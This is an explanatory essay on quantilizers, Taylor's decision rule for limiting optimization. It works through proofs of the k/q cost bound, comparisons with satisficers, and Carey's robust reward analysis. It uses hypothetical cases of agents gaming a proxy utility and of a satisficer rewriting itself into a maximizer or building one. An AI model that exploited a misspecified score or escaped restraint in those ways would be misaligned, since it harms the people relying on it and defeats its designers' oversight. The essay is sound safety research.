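# Quantilizers and the need for a trustworthy base distribution

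## What a quantilizer is and why it was proposed

A quantilizer is a decision rule for artificial agents. The standard model of an ideal agent, the expected utility maximizer, scores every available action and takes the one with the highest expected score. A quantilizer uses the same scores but starts with a probability distribution over actions that people have some reason to trust, such as the actions a competent person might take. It then picks an action at random from the best-scoring part of that distribution, perhaps the top 10% or 1%. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, proposed the rule in 2015 as a way to get useful work from a powerful system whose designers have not managed to write down everything they care about.

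### Maximizing an incomplete score

Taylor illustrated the problem with a trading system in the abstract of her paper, which MIRI posted in *New paper*. An expected utility maximizer has the task of making money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Its designers would count a crash as a bad result, but they left it out of the score. The maximizer compares strategies on profit alone, so it takes the most profitable one even if that strategy causes a crash and a harmless one earns only a dollar less.

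This problem is systematic. Among ordinary trading strategies, profit is a decent guide to what the designers want, but it becomes a worse guide at the extremes, because an action that scores far above the ordinary ones often does so by sacrificing something the score leaves out. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to collapse once people use it for control. A paperclip factory that makes more clips is usually worth more to its owner, but one that makes an enormous number has probably used up things the owner would rather have kept.

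The proxy utility, U, is the score that the system works from. The hidden cost of an action, c, is the harm that U fails to count, so the action's true worth is U − c. The hidden cost is zero when U scores the action correctly and positive when U overrates it. The designers do not know c, so they cannot simply have the system maximize U − c.

They may instead have a base distribution, γ (gamma), which is a probability distribution over actions that they trust to be safe on average. This means they trust that the mean base cost, k, is small, where k is the expected hidden cost of one action drawn from γ. Nobody can observe the hidden cost, but Ryan Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, gives an intuition for this trust. A teacher who writes down a reward may forget some possible failures, but should not forget the mistakes they make all the time. If γ describes what the teacher does,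 the failures missing from U should be rare under γ, and k should be small.

Even when k is small, some actions can be catastrophic, provided that γ gives them a low enough probability. A maximizer ignores that probability, but a quantilizer is designed to take it into account.

### The definition

A q-quantilizer, with 0 < q ≤ 1, ranks the actions by U from best to worst and keeps actions from the top of the list until their total probability under γ reaches q. It discards the rest and divides each remaining action's probability by q, so that the probabilities sum to 1. It then draws one action at random according to these new probabilities.

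In symbols, let H(a) be the probability under γ of all actions that score strictly higher than a, and let T(a) be the probability of all actions that score exactly the same as a, with a itself included. The q-quantilizer takes action a with probability

$$
Q_q(a) =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{\gamma(a)}{q} & \text{if } H(a) + T(a) \le q \\[2ex]
\dfrac{\gamma(a)}{q}\cdot\dfrac{q - H(a)}{T(a)} & \text{if } H(a) < q < H(a) + T(a) \\[2ex]
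0 & \text{if } H(a) \ge q
\end{cases}
$$

The first line covers actions fully inside the slice, and the last covers actions outside it. The middle line covers a group of tied actions that straddles the cut-off. The group gets the probability left over after the higher-ranked actions, and its members share it in proportion to their probability under γ. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a mathematical analysis of quantilizers and other decision rules, splits ties the same way.

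Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.1, so the slice has room for 100 of them. Sixty actions outrank all the others, and the next 80 tie. Each of the sixty gets probability 1/100. That leaves 0.4 for the 80 tied actions, or 0.005 each.

The middle line also applies when a single common action has more probability than fits in the slice. If people take the top-scoring action 30% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it every time. Its probability rises by a factor of a little over three, well under the factor of ten that q = 0.1 allows. No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q, and the safety guarantee depends on this limit.

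The definition requires ranking every action, which is rarely practical. If q is not too small, one can approximate a quantilizer by drawing a large batch of actions from γ, scoring each one, and choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the batch. The smaller q is, the larger the batch must be for that fraction to contain enough actions.

### A thousand plans

In a toy example, a system must choose one of 1,000 plans, all equally likely under γ. The plan that scores highest on U is a disaster with a hidden cost of 1,000, and the other 999 have no hidden cost. The mean base cost is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, so k = 1.

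A maximizer picks the top plan, which is the disastrous one, and causes harm of 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random among the best 100 plans. It has a 1/100 chance of picking the disastrous one, so its expected harm is 1,000 × 1/100 = 10. A system that draws from γ has an expected harm of 1.

| Rule | Plans in the draw | Chance of the disastrous plan | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
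| Draw from γ (q = 1) | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Maximizer | 1 | certain | 1,000 |

Every expected cost in the table equals k divided by q (for the maximizer, q = 0.001), which is the highest expected cost a quantilizer can have. MIRI reports Taylor's result that relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most ten times as much, in expectation, as relying on γ, and relying on a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. The toy case reaches this limit because the disaster ranks first. If it ranked 500th, the 0.1-quantilizer would never draw it, while drawing from γ would still have an expected cost of 1. So quantilizing can be safer than drawing from the base distribution, but nobody can count on that without knowing where the disasters rank.

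The two ends of the table show the extremes of q. At q = 1 the slice is the whole of γ, so the quantilizer only imitates the base distribution; Carey treats imitation as this special case. As q shrinks, the slice narrows toward the top-scoring plan, and Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) describes a 0-quantilizer as a utility maximizer. This is shorthand for the limit as q approaches 0, since q = 0 itself would mean dividing by zero. Even with a tiny q, a quantilizer never chooses an action to which γ gives no probability, so it maximizes U only over the actions γ might produce, which can be a much smaller set than everything physically possible. With 1,000 equally likely plans, the quantilizer reaches the limit already at q = 0.001, where only the top-scoring plan is left in the draw.

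MIRI describes a quantilizer built on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, in which the utility function U favours effective and perhaps novel strategies and the base distribution γ favours predictable ones. Suppose a system's task is to reduce cancer rates. It could do this by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, and a carelessly specified U might give that plan an excellent score. But hardly any doctor or health official would propose it. If γ reflects this by giving the plan a very small probability, the quantilizer will seldom choose it, however well it scores.

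### Why not just accept a good enough action?

An older and simpler idea for restraining a maximizer is satisficing, in which an agent accepts any action whose expected utility clears some threshold. MIRI presents quantilization as a formalization of satisficing, though the two rules behave quite differently once an agent can alter itself or build other agents.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) explained why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. His example is a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips in expectation, which it meets by being 90% sure of having made ten. A paperclip maximizer in the same position would always achieve at least as high an expected number. So if the satisficer's plan for reaching nine is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to hit the target.

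BruceyB, a commenter on the post, gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and it gets ten if it refuses them. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would hold out for the ten, for an expected total of exactly 9.

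Another commenter objected that this depends on how one models the agent. If paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing to its utility, it has no reason to switch. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that he expects a bounded maximizer to keep obsessively counting its clips. He concluded that, without very well-designed criteria to ban the switch, one should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers. That seems too strong, since a satisficer that already meets its threshold has no need to change anything. But it is still troubling that the satisficing rule permits the switch. Even a satisficer that cannot edit its own code could build a separate maximizer to do the work.

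In the same discussion, a commenter asked what a satisficing agent does when it has two ways of meeting its goal, and suggested that a good enough answer might make such an agent safe. The definition of a satisficer leaves this open. If the best 100 of the thousand plans meet the threshold, a satisficer may choose any of them. If it searches from the top of the ranking, it will pick the disastrous plan every time and still fit the definition. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses among the same 100 plans, but it must pick each with probability 1 in 100.

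A quantilizer also has no target level of utility to reach. Its cut-off is a fraction of γ, so it always leaves a probability mass of q to draw from, whereas a satisficer whose threshold is set higher than ordinary plans can reach will accept only extraordinary ones. (The price is that a quantilizer promises no particular level of performance. If the best 1% of γ is mediocre, so is a 0.01-quantilizer.)

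Building a maximizer can be an excellent way to satisfice, but it is not in general a way to quantilize, because "build a maximizer and let it decide" is itself one of the ranked actions and has its own probability under γ. If that probability is one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer takes the action with a probability of one in ten thousand, even if it scores higher on U than every other action.

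MIRI is right to say only that quantilization can *potentially* avoid the objection, when the base distribution γ gives delegation a very low probability. The protection weakens as q shrinks, and at q equal to one in a million this quantilizer would be certain to build the maximizer. It also depends on where γ comes from. Software engineers launch optimization programs every day, so delegating to an optimizer may not be unlikely under a γ based on their behavior.

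### Where the idea came from

Armstrong published four more posts on satisficers in the spring of 2015, according to the *Satisficer* page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place. Taylor came to quantilizers from a related question. Her earlier post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* discusses systems that learn a concept from human judgments but go wrong on edge cases, which lie outside the domain that the training data naturally covers. Her partial solution was to compare the system's behaviour with a "natural" distribution, and the base distribution γ serves the same purpose in a quantilizer.

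LessWrong's *Quantilization* page dates her first post on quantilizers to 28 September 2015. A second post, on 9 January 2016, recast the rule as a defence against Goodhart's law. On this account, the agent treats U as an estimate that is accurate on average over γ, and chooses cautiously, as if the errors fell in the worst possible places. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, is listed among the papers for the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

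The proposal's ambition was limited, as that title suggests, though Taylor did look for ways to extend the rule. One was "targeted-impact" quantilization, which would keep a system's impact low inside one restricted domain without requiring it to be low everywhere. But MIRI's announcement warned that the method was not a magic bullet and that much depends on how one specifies γ. Three years later Carey called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far and complained that the field had given it little attention, partly, he thought, because of confusion about what formal problem it solves. LessWrong's page describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

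Jermyn points out that building a quantilizer requires a distribution that the designers could draw from many times without hitting a bad output, but nobody knows how to write such a distribution down explicitly. He suggests that the natural substitute is a generative model trained on human actions.

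## The bound on expected cost, and why no other rule does better

The case for drawing from the top slice of the base distribution rests on a short proof, wherever that distribution comes from. The proof takes γ as given and assumes that hidden costs are never negative.

### The proof

The proof starts from the cap on each action's density ratio, which is how many times likelier the action is under the quantilizer than under γ:

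$$
Q_q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a
$$

By definition, actions inside the slice meet the cap exactly and actions outside it have probability zero, so only a tied group at the cut-off needs checking. Each action in that group gets γ(a)/q multiplied by (q − H)/T, which is below 1 because the group's base probability, T, is larger than the q − H left for it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the same cap for a slightly different version, which orders tied actions arbitrarily and gives the last one included whatever probability remains.

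Now multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions. Since c(a) is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{k}{q}
$$

That completes the proof. The score U determines which actions land in the slice, but the cap holds for any ranking, so the limit would still be k/q even if a saboteur had written U to put the worst actions first. The bound depends on the hidden cost only through its average under γ, so nobody needs to know which actions are costly. If c is 1 for disastrous actions and 0 for the rest, then k is the catastrophe rate p, and the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most p/q.

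Repeated sampling also explains the factor 1/q. If a system draws actions from γ until one lands in the top slice, it needs 1/q draws on average, and the last action drawn has the quantilizer's distribution. If the system carried out every action it drew, its expected total cost would be k per draw, or k/q altogether. The last action is one of those draws, so its expected cost can't exceed k/q.

*Learning a concept using only positive examples*, which Taylor wrote before she introduced quantilizers, already contains the inequality. Its running example is a nanofactory that should print burritos resembling a set of training burritos. Suppose the factory can print only some of the burritos in the natural distribution, so the system samples only from those. If all the printable ones happen to contain hostile nanomachines, the system is certain to print one, however rare they were in the natural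 distribution. Taylor measured the danger in "bits of unnaturalness", the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio of the restricted density to the natural one. If one natural burrito in a million is printable, the restriction adds about 20 bits, and the expected cost could rise a millionfold. A quantilizer restricts γ to its high-scoring actions in the same way, but its designers choose how many bits to add. A 0.1-quantilizer adds at most 3.3 bits, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 6.6.

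### When the quantilizer reaches the limit

For q below 1, γ is a mixture of the slice and everything left over. A draw from γ comes from the slice with probability q and from the remainder with probability 1 − q, so

$$
k = q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{slice}}[c] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[c]
$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is the slice term, E_slice[c]. It equals k/q when none of the hidden cost falls in the remainder, and zero when all of it does.

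In the thousand-plan example, the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is 10 if the disaster ranks anywhere from 1st to 100th, and zero if it ranks lower. If there are instead two disasters costing 500 each, one ranked 50th and the other 700th, k is still 1 but the quantilizer's expected cost is 5. If every plan costs 1, the quantilizer's expected cost is 1, the same as γ's.

If U is instead unrelated to harm, the single disaster is equally likely to have any rank. It falls in the slice one time in ten, and the quantilizer's expected cost, averaged over the possible rankings, is 1, the same as for γ. The factor of 1/q covers the case in which U systematically favours harmful actions, which Goodhart's law gives us reason to worry about.

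### Why no other rule does better

The bound would matter less if another rule could satisfy it and still score higher on U. Taylor proved that none can. She began from a requirement, the conservative cost constraint, which a policy P satisfies if

$$
\mathbb{E}_{P}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c] \quad \text{for every non-negative cost function } c
$$

Among all the policies that satisfy this constraint, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected U.

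The constraint is strict because it must hold for every cost function. Suppose a policy P gives some action a\* probability greater than γ(a\*)/q. If γ(a\*) > 0, choose the cost function that assigns 1/γ(a\*) to a\* and zero to everything else. Its average is 1 under γ and P(a\*)/γ(a\*) under P, which is more than 1/q, so P breaks the constraint. If γ(a\*) = 0, a positive cost on a\* alone averages zero under γ but more than zero under P, so P again breaks the constraint. Any policy that satisfies the constraint therefore obeys the same cap as the quantilizer, P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a. By the proof of the bound, any policy under this cap also satisfies the constraint, so the two conditions are equivalent.

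What remains is to find the highest-scoring policy under the cap. With 1,000 equally likely plans and q = 0.1, no plan may have a probability above 1/100, so a policy must spread itself over at least 100 plans. Clearly it should use the best 100. The general argument is the same: if a policy gives any probability to a low-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is below its cap, moving some probability upward raises expected U. The moves run out when every action above a certain score is at its cap and every action below it has nothing, which is the q-quantilizer. (How a policy divides the probability among actions tied on the cut-off makes no difference to its score.)

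Carey gives a version of the theorem that applies to any rule. If a rule only uses actions γ might produce, and t is the largest factor by which it raises any action's probability above that under γ, then some cost function with mean k under γ gives the rule an expected cost of tk. A quantilizer with q = 1/t has the same worst case and scores at least as high on U.

Other rules can do much worse than a quantilizer. Suppose the 1,000 plans score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. A simple compromise between imitating and maximizing is to toss a coin, draw from γ on heads and take the top plan on tails. This gives an expected score of 750.25. But the top plan now has a probability of just over one half, about 500 times its probability under γ, so the worst-case expected cost is about 500k. A 0.5-quantilizer, which picks at random from the better half of the plans, has an expected score of 750.5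 and a worst-case expected cost of 2k. A quantilizer with the same worst-case expected cost as the coin toss would have an expected score of about 999.5.

### Rewarding typical actions is a different rule

A natural alternative is to keep the maximizer and pay it to behave normally. The system would choose the action that maximizes

$$
U(a) + \lambda \log \gamma(a)
$$

where λ sets how much typicality is worth. This looks like another way of staying close to γ, but it has no comparable bound.

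In the 1,000-plan example, every plan is equally likely under γ, so every plan gets the same bonus. The bonus therefore has no effect on the choice, whatever the value of λ, and the system always takes the disastrous top plan.

An uneven γ helps only up to a point. A plan with a probability of one in a thousand gets a bonus about 6.9λ larger than a plan with a probability of one in a million (λ times the natural logarithm of 1,000). If an error in U puts the rarer plan ahead by more than that, the rule always chooses it over the other. A badly specified U can assign scores high enough to outweigh any fixed penalty for rarity, but the quantilizer's cap on an action's probability doesn't depend on its score.

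A rule that always picks one action a gives it a density ratio of 1/γ(a), so the worst-case cost is k/γ(a). That may be tolerable if people take the action 30% of the time, but the cost rises as actions are described more finely, because each one has a smaller share of γ. Carey points out that the loss of any such rule becomes unbounded as the set of actions approaches a continuum, where each exact action has probability zero. As far as he knew in 2019, every published method for combining reinforcement learning with imitation was a variation on a weighted sum of the two, and none was designed to handle errors in the reward. His objection applies when such a method settles on a single action. A method that instead penalizes how far the whole policy moves from γ can leave the policy random, and its guarantees are different.

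The same reasoning explains why a quantilizer draws at random instead of always picking a plan a little below the top. A rule that always took the 50th-best plan would avoid a disaster ranked first but would always choose one ranked 50th. In that case its expected cost would be 1,000, compared with 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

### Goodhart's law with a limit on the damage

In a January 2016 post, Taylor reached the same rule from a different premise. The post treats U as an estimate of the designers' true objective, V, and assumes that the mean absolute error of U under γ is at most k.

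$$
\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\,|U(a) - V(a)|\,\big] \le k
$$

Suppose k = 5 and the plans score from 1 to 1,000 as before. An average error of 5 allows U to be perfectly accurate on 999 plans and wrong by 5,000 on the remaining one. If that is the top plan, a maximizer takes an action whose true value is −4,000. In this model, Goodhart's law takes effect when U is accurate on most plans but badly wrong on the one the maximizer chooses. A bound on the average error under γ barely limits the error on rare actions, since an action with probability γ(a) can have an error as large as k/γ(a).

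Quantilizing limits how much of the error a system can run into. The absolute error is itself a non-negative function of the action, so the earlier proof applies to it directly, and an estimate with a mean error of k under γ has a mean error of at most k/q under the quantilizer. The true utility is then guaranteed to be at least

$$
\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}
$$

Taylor asked which rule guarantees the highest true utility when V is as unfavourable as the condition allows. In the worst case V is never above U, because underrating an action uses up some of the permitted error and only makes the outcome better than expected. The cost c = U − V is therefore non-negative, and the problem is the one already solved. For a suitable q, the quantilizer is the best rule.

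The example shows why no rule can guarantee more than the quantilizer does. The 0.1-quantilizer picks from the plans that score 901 to 1,000, whose mean score is 950.5. Subtracting k/q = 50 leaves a guarantee of 900.5. If every plan scoring above 900.5 is really worth 900.5, and U is right about all the others, then no plan is worth more than 900.5 and no rule can do better. The error limit allows this case, because the top 100 plans are overrated by 50 on average, which makes the average error over all 1,000 plans exactly 5. Drawing from γ guarantees only 495.5.

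The general solution has the same form. Find the score M at which the average excess of U over M, counting lower scores as zero excess, equals k:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\max(U(a) - M,\, 0)\big] = k
$$

Then set q to the probability under γ of scoring above M. That quantilizer guarantees a true utility of M. Taylor also let the agent decline to act, which has a utility of zero, and it should do so whenever the guarantee is negative. With an average error of 600 in the example, even drawing from γ guarantees only −99.5, so the system should do nothing.

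### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem bounds the average cost. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, it permits a system that does harm of 10 every time, or one that does harm of 1,000 once in a hundred decisions. It limits the chance of a large loss, since the probability of a hidden cost of x or more can't exceed k/(qx), which is 1% for a cost of 1,000. But if the loss is irreversible, an acceptable average may not be reassuring. The bound is also for a single decision, and it weakens when a system draws repeatedly.

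The bound is relative to k, which the theorem does not supply, and the proof works just as well for a γ full of disasters. If k is fixed and costs are non-negative, a quantilizer's true utility can fall below γ's by at most (1/q − 1)k, or 9k for a 0.1-quantilizer, since it scores at least as well as γ on U. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* therefore overstated the problem in warning that bounding the loss does not bound how much worse a quantilizer can perform than a random actor. But the commenter is right that people hope the rule will keep a system away from edge cases in which humanity could lose most of its future. If γ itself carries a noticeable risk of such a loss, 9k is enormous.

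The optimality result also assumes that an adversary chooses the hidden cost. MIRI claims only that quantilization is optimal among strategies that are low-cost in this respect. Designers who know something about where the harm lies may do better with another rule. If they are confident that the worst plans are concentrated at the very top of the ranking, they could skip the best 50 plans and draw from the next 100. That rule has the same cap on its density ratio and the same worst-case cost as the 0.1-quantilizer, with a lower expected U. In the toy case it never picks the disaster. It still counts as worse under the theorem because an adversary who knew the rule would move the disaster to 51st place or below.

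A different adversary can also make a different rule optimal. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) analyses a game in which the adversary may assign any cost C(x) to an action x, but incurs a penalty of p₀(x)e^{βC(x)}, where p₀ is a reference distribution and β a constant. Because the penalty grows exponentially with the cost, it deters the adversary from putting one huge cost on a rare action, the move that defeats most rules in Taylor's setting. The adversary does best by setting costs so that U − C is the same for every action, so the agent gains nothing by preferring one to another. The agent's optimal policy multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^{βU(x)}. This policy has no cut-off, so mediocre actions keep a small probability, and the density ratio keeps rising with the score.

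## What the bound assumes about hidden costs

The proof of the k/q bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative, which means U can overrate an action but never underrate it. Most real scores do both. A hospital that scores its doctors on waiting times will miss some of the harm they do by rushing, as well as the good done by a doctor who spends an extra hour with one patient. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how large that uncounted good can be.

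### The robust reward problem

To study this, Carey built a more general model, which he calls the robust reward problem. The true performance of an action is U(a) + I(a), where I, the implicit reward, is everything the designers care about that U leaves out. I is negative for a hidden cost and positive for a hidden benefit. The system has access to U and to γ, which in this model is the distribution of human demonstrations, but not to I.

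If I could be anything at all, no policy could promise good performance. So Carey requires the demonstrations to be k-adequate, which means that

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[I(a)] \ge -k
$$

The condition restricts only the net average, so a large hidden benefit on one action can offset a large hidden harm on another. Each policy's guarantee is its expected true performance under the worst I that the condition allows. Which policy has the best guarantee depends on whether I has an upper limit, a lower limit or neither.

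### A limit on hidden benefits

Suppose no action has a hidden benefit larger than b. Then b − I(a) is never negative, and its average under γ is at most b + k. The earlier proof applies to this shifted quantity, so its average under a q-quantilizer is at most (b + k)/q. Rearranging gives

$$
\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U + I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b
$$

With b = 0 this is the original bound. The last term appears because an adversary can assign a benefit of b to every action outside the slice. The quantilizer never takes those actions, but their benefits improve the average, so the adversary can add more harm inside the slice.

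Carey proves that some quantilizer still has the best guarantee of any policy. The best q depends on b, however. Take the 1,000 equally likely plans that score from 1 to 1,000, with k = 5:

| Largest possible hidden benefit (b) | Best q | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 900.5 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 815.5 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 620.5 |
| 495 or more | 1 | 495.5 |

As the possible hidden benefits grow, the best q rises until it reaches 1, where the quantilizer samples from the whole of γ and so only imitates it. The original theorem assumes that b = 0, so it needs no estimate of b. If a designer makes the same assumption and sets q = 0.1 when b is really 120, the guarantee is −179.5 instead of 900.5.

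### A limit on hidden harm only

Suppose that no action's hidden harm exceeds h, but hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large. Every policy's expected true performance is then at least its expected U minus h. A system that relies on this bound on harm may as well take the top-scoring action, which guarantees the maximum of U minus h. Imitation instead guarantees the average of U under γ, minus k.

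With the same thousand plans and h = 100, maximizing guarantees 900 and imitating guarantees 495.5. With h = 800, maximizing guarantees 200, so imitation is better. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 850.5 in the first case and 150.5 in the second, which is less than maximizing does both times. The adversary can give all 100 plans in the slice the full hidden harm and restore the average by giving the other 900 hidden benefits. When h = 100, a benefit of less than 6 on each of the 900 is enough.

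Mixing the two strategies doesn't help either. A policy that tosses a coin between imitating and maximizing has a guarantee halfway between theirs, about 698 when h = 100. Carey states the general theorem too strongly, claiming that no policy's guarantee can exceed the smaller of the two. Maximizing is a counterexample, since it guarantees 900 here and imitating guarantees 495.5. His proof shows that any policy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the two, so none can exceed the larger one, which is enough for his conclusion.

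With h = 800 and no hidden benefits, the 0.1-quantilizer would still guarantee 900.5, far more than either rival, so this case does not show that a limit on harm hurts quantilizers.

### No limit in either direction

If the hidden cost I can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution γ has any guarantee. Any other policy must take some action more often than γ does and some other action less often. An adversary can assign a huge harm to the action the policy takes more often and a huge benefit to the one it takes less often, sized so that they cancel in expectation under γ. Under the policy, the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit, and scaling both up makes the expected loss arbitrarily large.

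Even a tiny departure from γ can cause a large expected loss. Suppose a policy matches γ except that it moves one ten-thousandth of probability from the bottom plan to the top one. If the top plan has a hidden harm of a billion, the bottom plan has a hidden benefit of a billion, and hidden harms and benefits average to zero under γ, the policy's expected loss is 200,000. So neither a quantilizer nor a learned imitator with small errors has a guarantee here.

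Which case applies depends on the task. In a pinball simulator Carey used for his experiments, the system sees the in-game score, and the designer dislikes one trick for trapping the ball. The implicit reward is a penalty for using the trick, so it is never positive and the original theorem holds. In another of his games, a simulated one-legged robot is scored on leaning forward, but the designer wants it to stay up and travel far. A robot that hops a long way without leaning much does better by the designer's standard than by its score, and here Carey puts no limit on I in either direction. He has also suggested that this unlimited case is the right model for a fully general autonomous system, whose actions can have large effects far into the future.

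### Does each action's cost need a limit?

If hidden costs are never negative, the proof of the guarantee requires their average under γ to be finite, but it doesn't require an upper bound on the cost of each action. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* claimed that the guarantee disappears without such a bound, which is wrong in this case. Jermyn accepted the claim and added that he doubted there were useful bounds on the cost.

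For example, suppose an endless list of actions in which action n has probability 1/2ⁿ under γ and a hidden cost of 1.5ⁿ, and U ranks later actions higher. The hidden cost grows without limit, from about 58 for action 10 to more than 600 million for action 50. But the costly actions are rare enough that the average hidden cost under γ is finite, with k = 3. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 draws from action 4 onwards, and its expected hidden cost is about 10, within the bound of 24. A maximizer would go as far down the list as it could, with no limit on the harm.

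If the cost of action n were 2ⁿ instead, each action would add exactly 1 to the average, making it infinite. The bound would then set no limit, but drawing from γ would also have an infinite expected cost, so the problem would be in the base distribution.

The limit that matters is on hidden *benefits*, which occur when the proxy utility U underrates an action. The commenter defined hidden cost as U minus the actual utility, so hidden benefits are negative hidden costs. Limiting them requires a lower bound on hidden cost, but the commenter asked for an upper bound.

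An upper bound on harm does help with estimating k. If people watch 10,000 independent draws from γ without seeing a disaster, they can be about 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is below 3 in 10,000. If they also know that no disaster has a cost above 1,000, disasters add at most 0.3 to k. Without that knowledge, the 10,000 draws put no limit on k, because one unseen disaster could be arbitrarily bad. Jermyn's doubt is more serious when read as a doubt about whether anyone could know k.

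The tail of the error distribution matters much more to a system that optimizes without restraint than to a quantilizer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the true goal and the measure. When that tail is long, optimizing the measure can set back the goal. The costs of 1.5ⁿ have a long tail, but a quantilizer with a fixed q still has a finite bound on its expected cost.

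### Butterfly effects

Ordinary actions may often have large hidden benefits as well as harms. When Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2015, she listed this possibility among the open questions and called it butterfly effects. Perhaps most things people do turn out either very good or very bad in the long run, and a superintelligence could predict which. The harms and benefits would cancel on average, so drawing from γ would be harmless on balance, but a quantilizer might keep most of the harm and lose the benefit that offset it. MIRI lists this among the method's known weaknesses, saying that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

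Suppose, for example, that 500 of the thousand plans have a hidden benefit of 10,000 and the other 500 have a hidden harm of 10,000. The net average is zero, so the demonstrations are k-adequate with k = 0. Putting that k into the original bound would suggest that a 0.1-quantilizer has no expected hidden cost. But if the top 100 plans are all harmful, its expected hidden cost is 10,000.

Much less than that would do damage. A 0.1-quantilizer averages 950.5 on U, against 500.5 for drawing from γ, a gain of 450. If the slice holds 53 harmful plans and 47 beneficial ones, the expected hidden cost is 600, which exceeds the gain.

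If U is unrelated to the long-run effects, chance alone will put 53 or more harmful plans in the slice about three times in ten. It will put 53 or more beneficial plans there just as often, so the average loss over the possible rankings is zero. The worry is that U is related to the effects. Suppose the ordinary decisions of a business sometimes create an industry and sometimes ruin one, and U counts only the firm's profit. If ruining rivals is more profitable than creating something that benefits everyone, the most profitable decisions will mostly be ruinous.

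The problem should also get worse as the system gets better at prediction. To a person who can't foresee long-run effects, every plan's expected long-run effect is about zero. A system that can foresee them will rank plans partly by those effects, so a small mistake in how U values them can bias which plans end up in the slice.

### Counting errors in both directions

One remedy is to define k as the mean absolute error of U under the base distribution, as Taylor did in her January 2016 post. Underrating an action then raises k as much as overrating it by the same amount, so the two errors can no longer cancel and the bound holds whatever the hidden benefits are.

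This fixes the butterfly case, at a price:

| What k measures | k in the example | k/q for q = 0.1 | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net harm | 0 | 0 | No |
| Harm only, ignoring benefits | 5,000 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Absolute error | 10,000 | 100,000 | Yes |

The worst the quantilizer can do in the example is 10,000. The valid bounds are so far above this, and above any score U can give, that they provide almost no information. With k = 10,000, even drawing from γ has a guaranteed true utility of only −9,499.5, so under Taylor's rule for negative guarantees the system does nothing. Yet drawing from γ is actually worth 500.5, because the effects cancel when the system copies people exactly. The stricter measure avoids the false guarantee by ignoring the cancellation that made γ safe.

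These measures differ in proportion to the average hidden benefit, so the choice between them hardly matters when hidden benefits are small. The absolute error, for example, exceeds the net harm by exactly twice the average hidden benefit.

Absolute error has the practical advantage that people can estimate it. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, proposes measuring how well the system's estimate of value performs on ordinary cases held back from training, then setting the amount of optimization accordingly. Upper limits on the error can also be derived from theory, but they tend to be loose. The post cites one that allows an error rate of about 16% for a classifier of handwritten digits whose true rate is estimated at 1.8%. If k is nine times too large, the quantilizer's guarantee is nine times weaker, or the slice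 has to be wider. The post acknowledges that held-back cases only help with outcomes people can evaluate, so they can't be used to check estimates of a plan's effects fifty years from now.

The post also shows that the quantilizer's optimality depends on the exact form of the assumption. Under Taylor's limit on the average error, the best policy is always a quantilizer. The post instead assumes that the system has a probability distribution over possible utilities and that the true utility is reasonably likely under it, on average over γ. The best policy then sometimes excludes the very top of the ranking as well as the bottom, because the estimates at the top are too noisy.

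### Targeted impact

Taylor also proposed a variant called targeted-impact quantilization. In MIRI's summary, the designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall. This may let them gain a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximization without a proportional rise in the costs.

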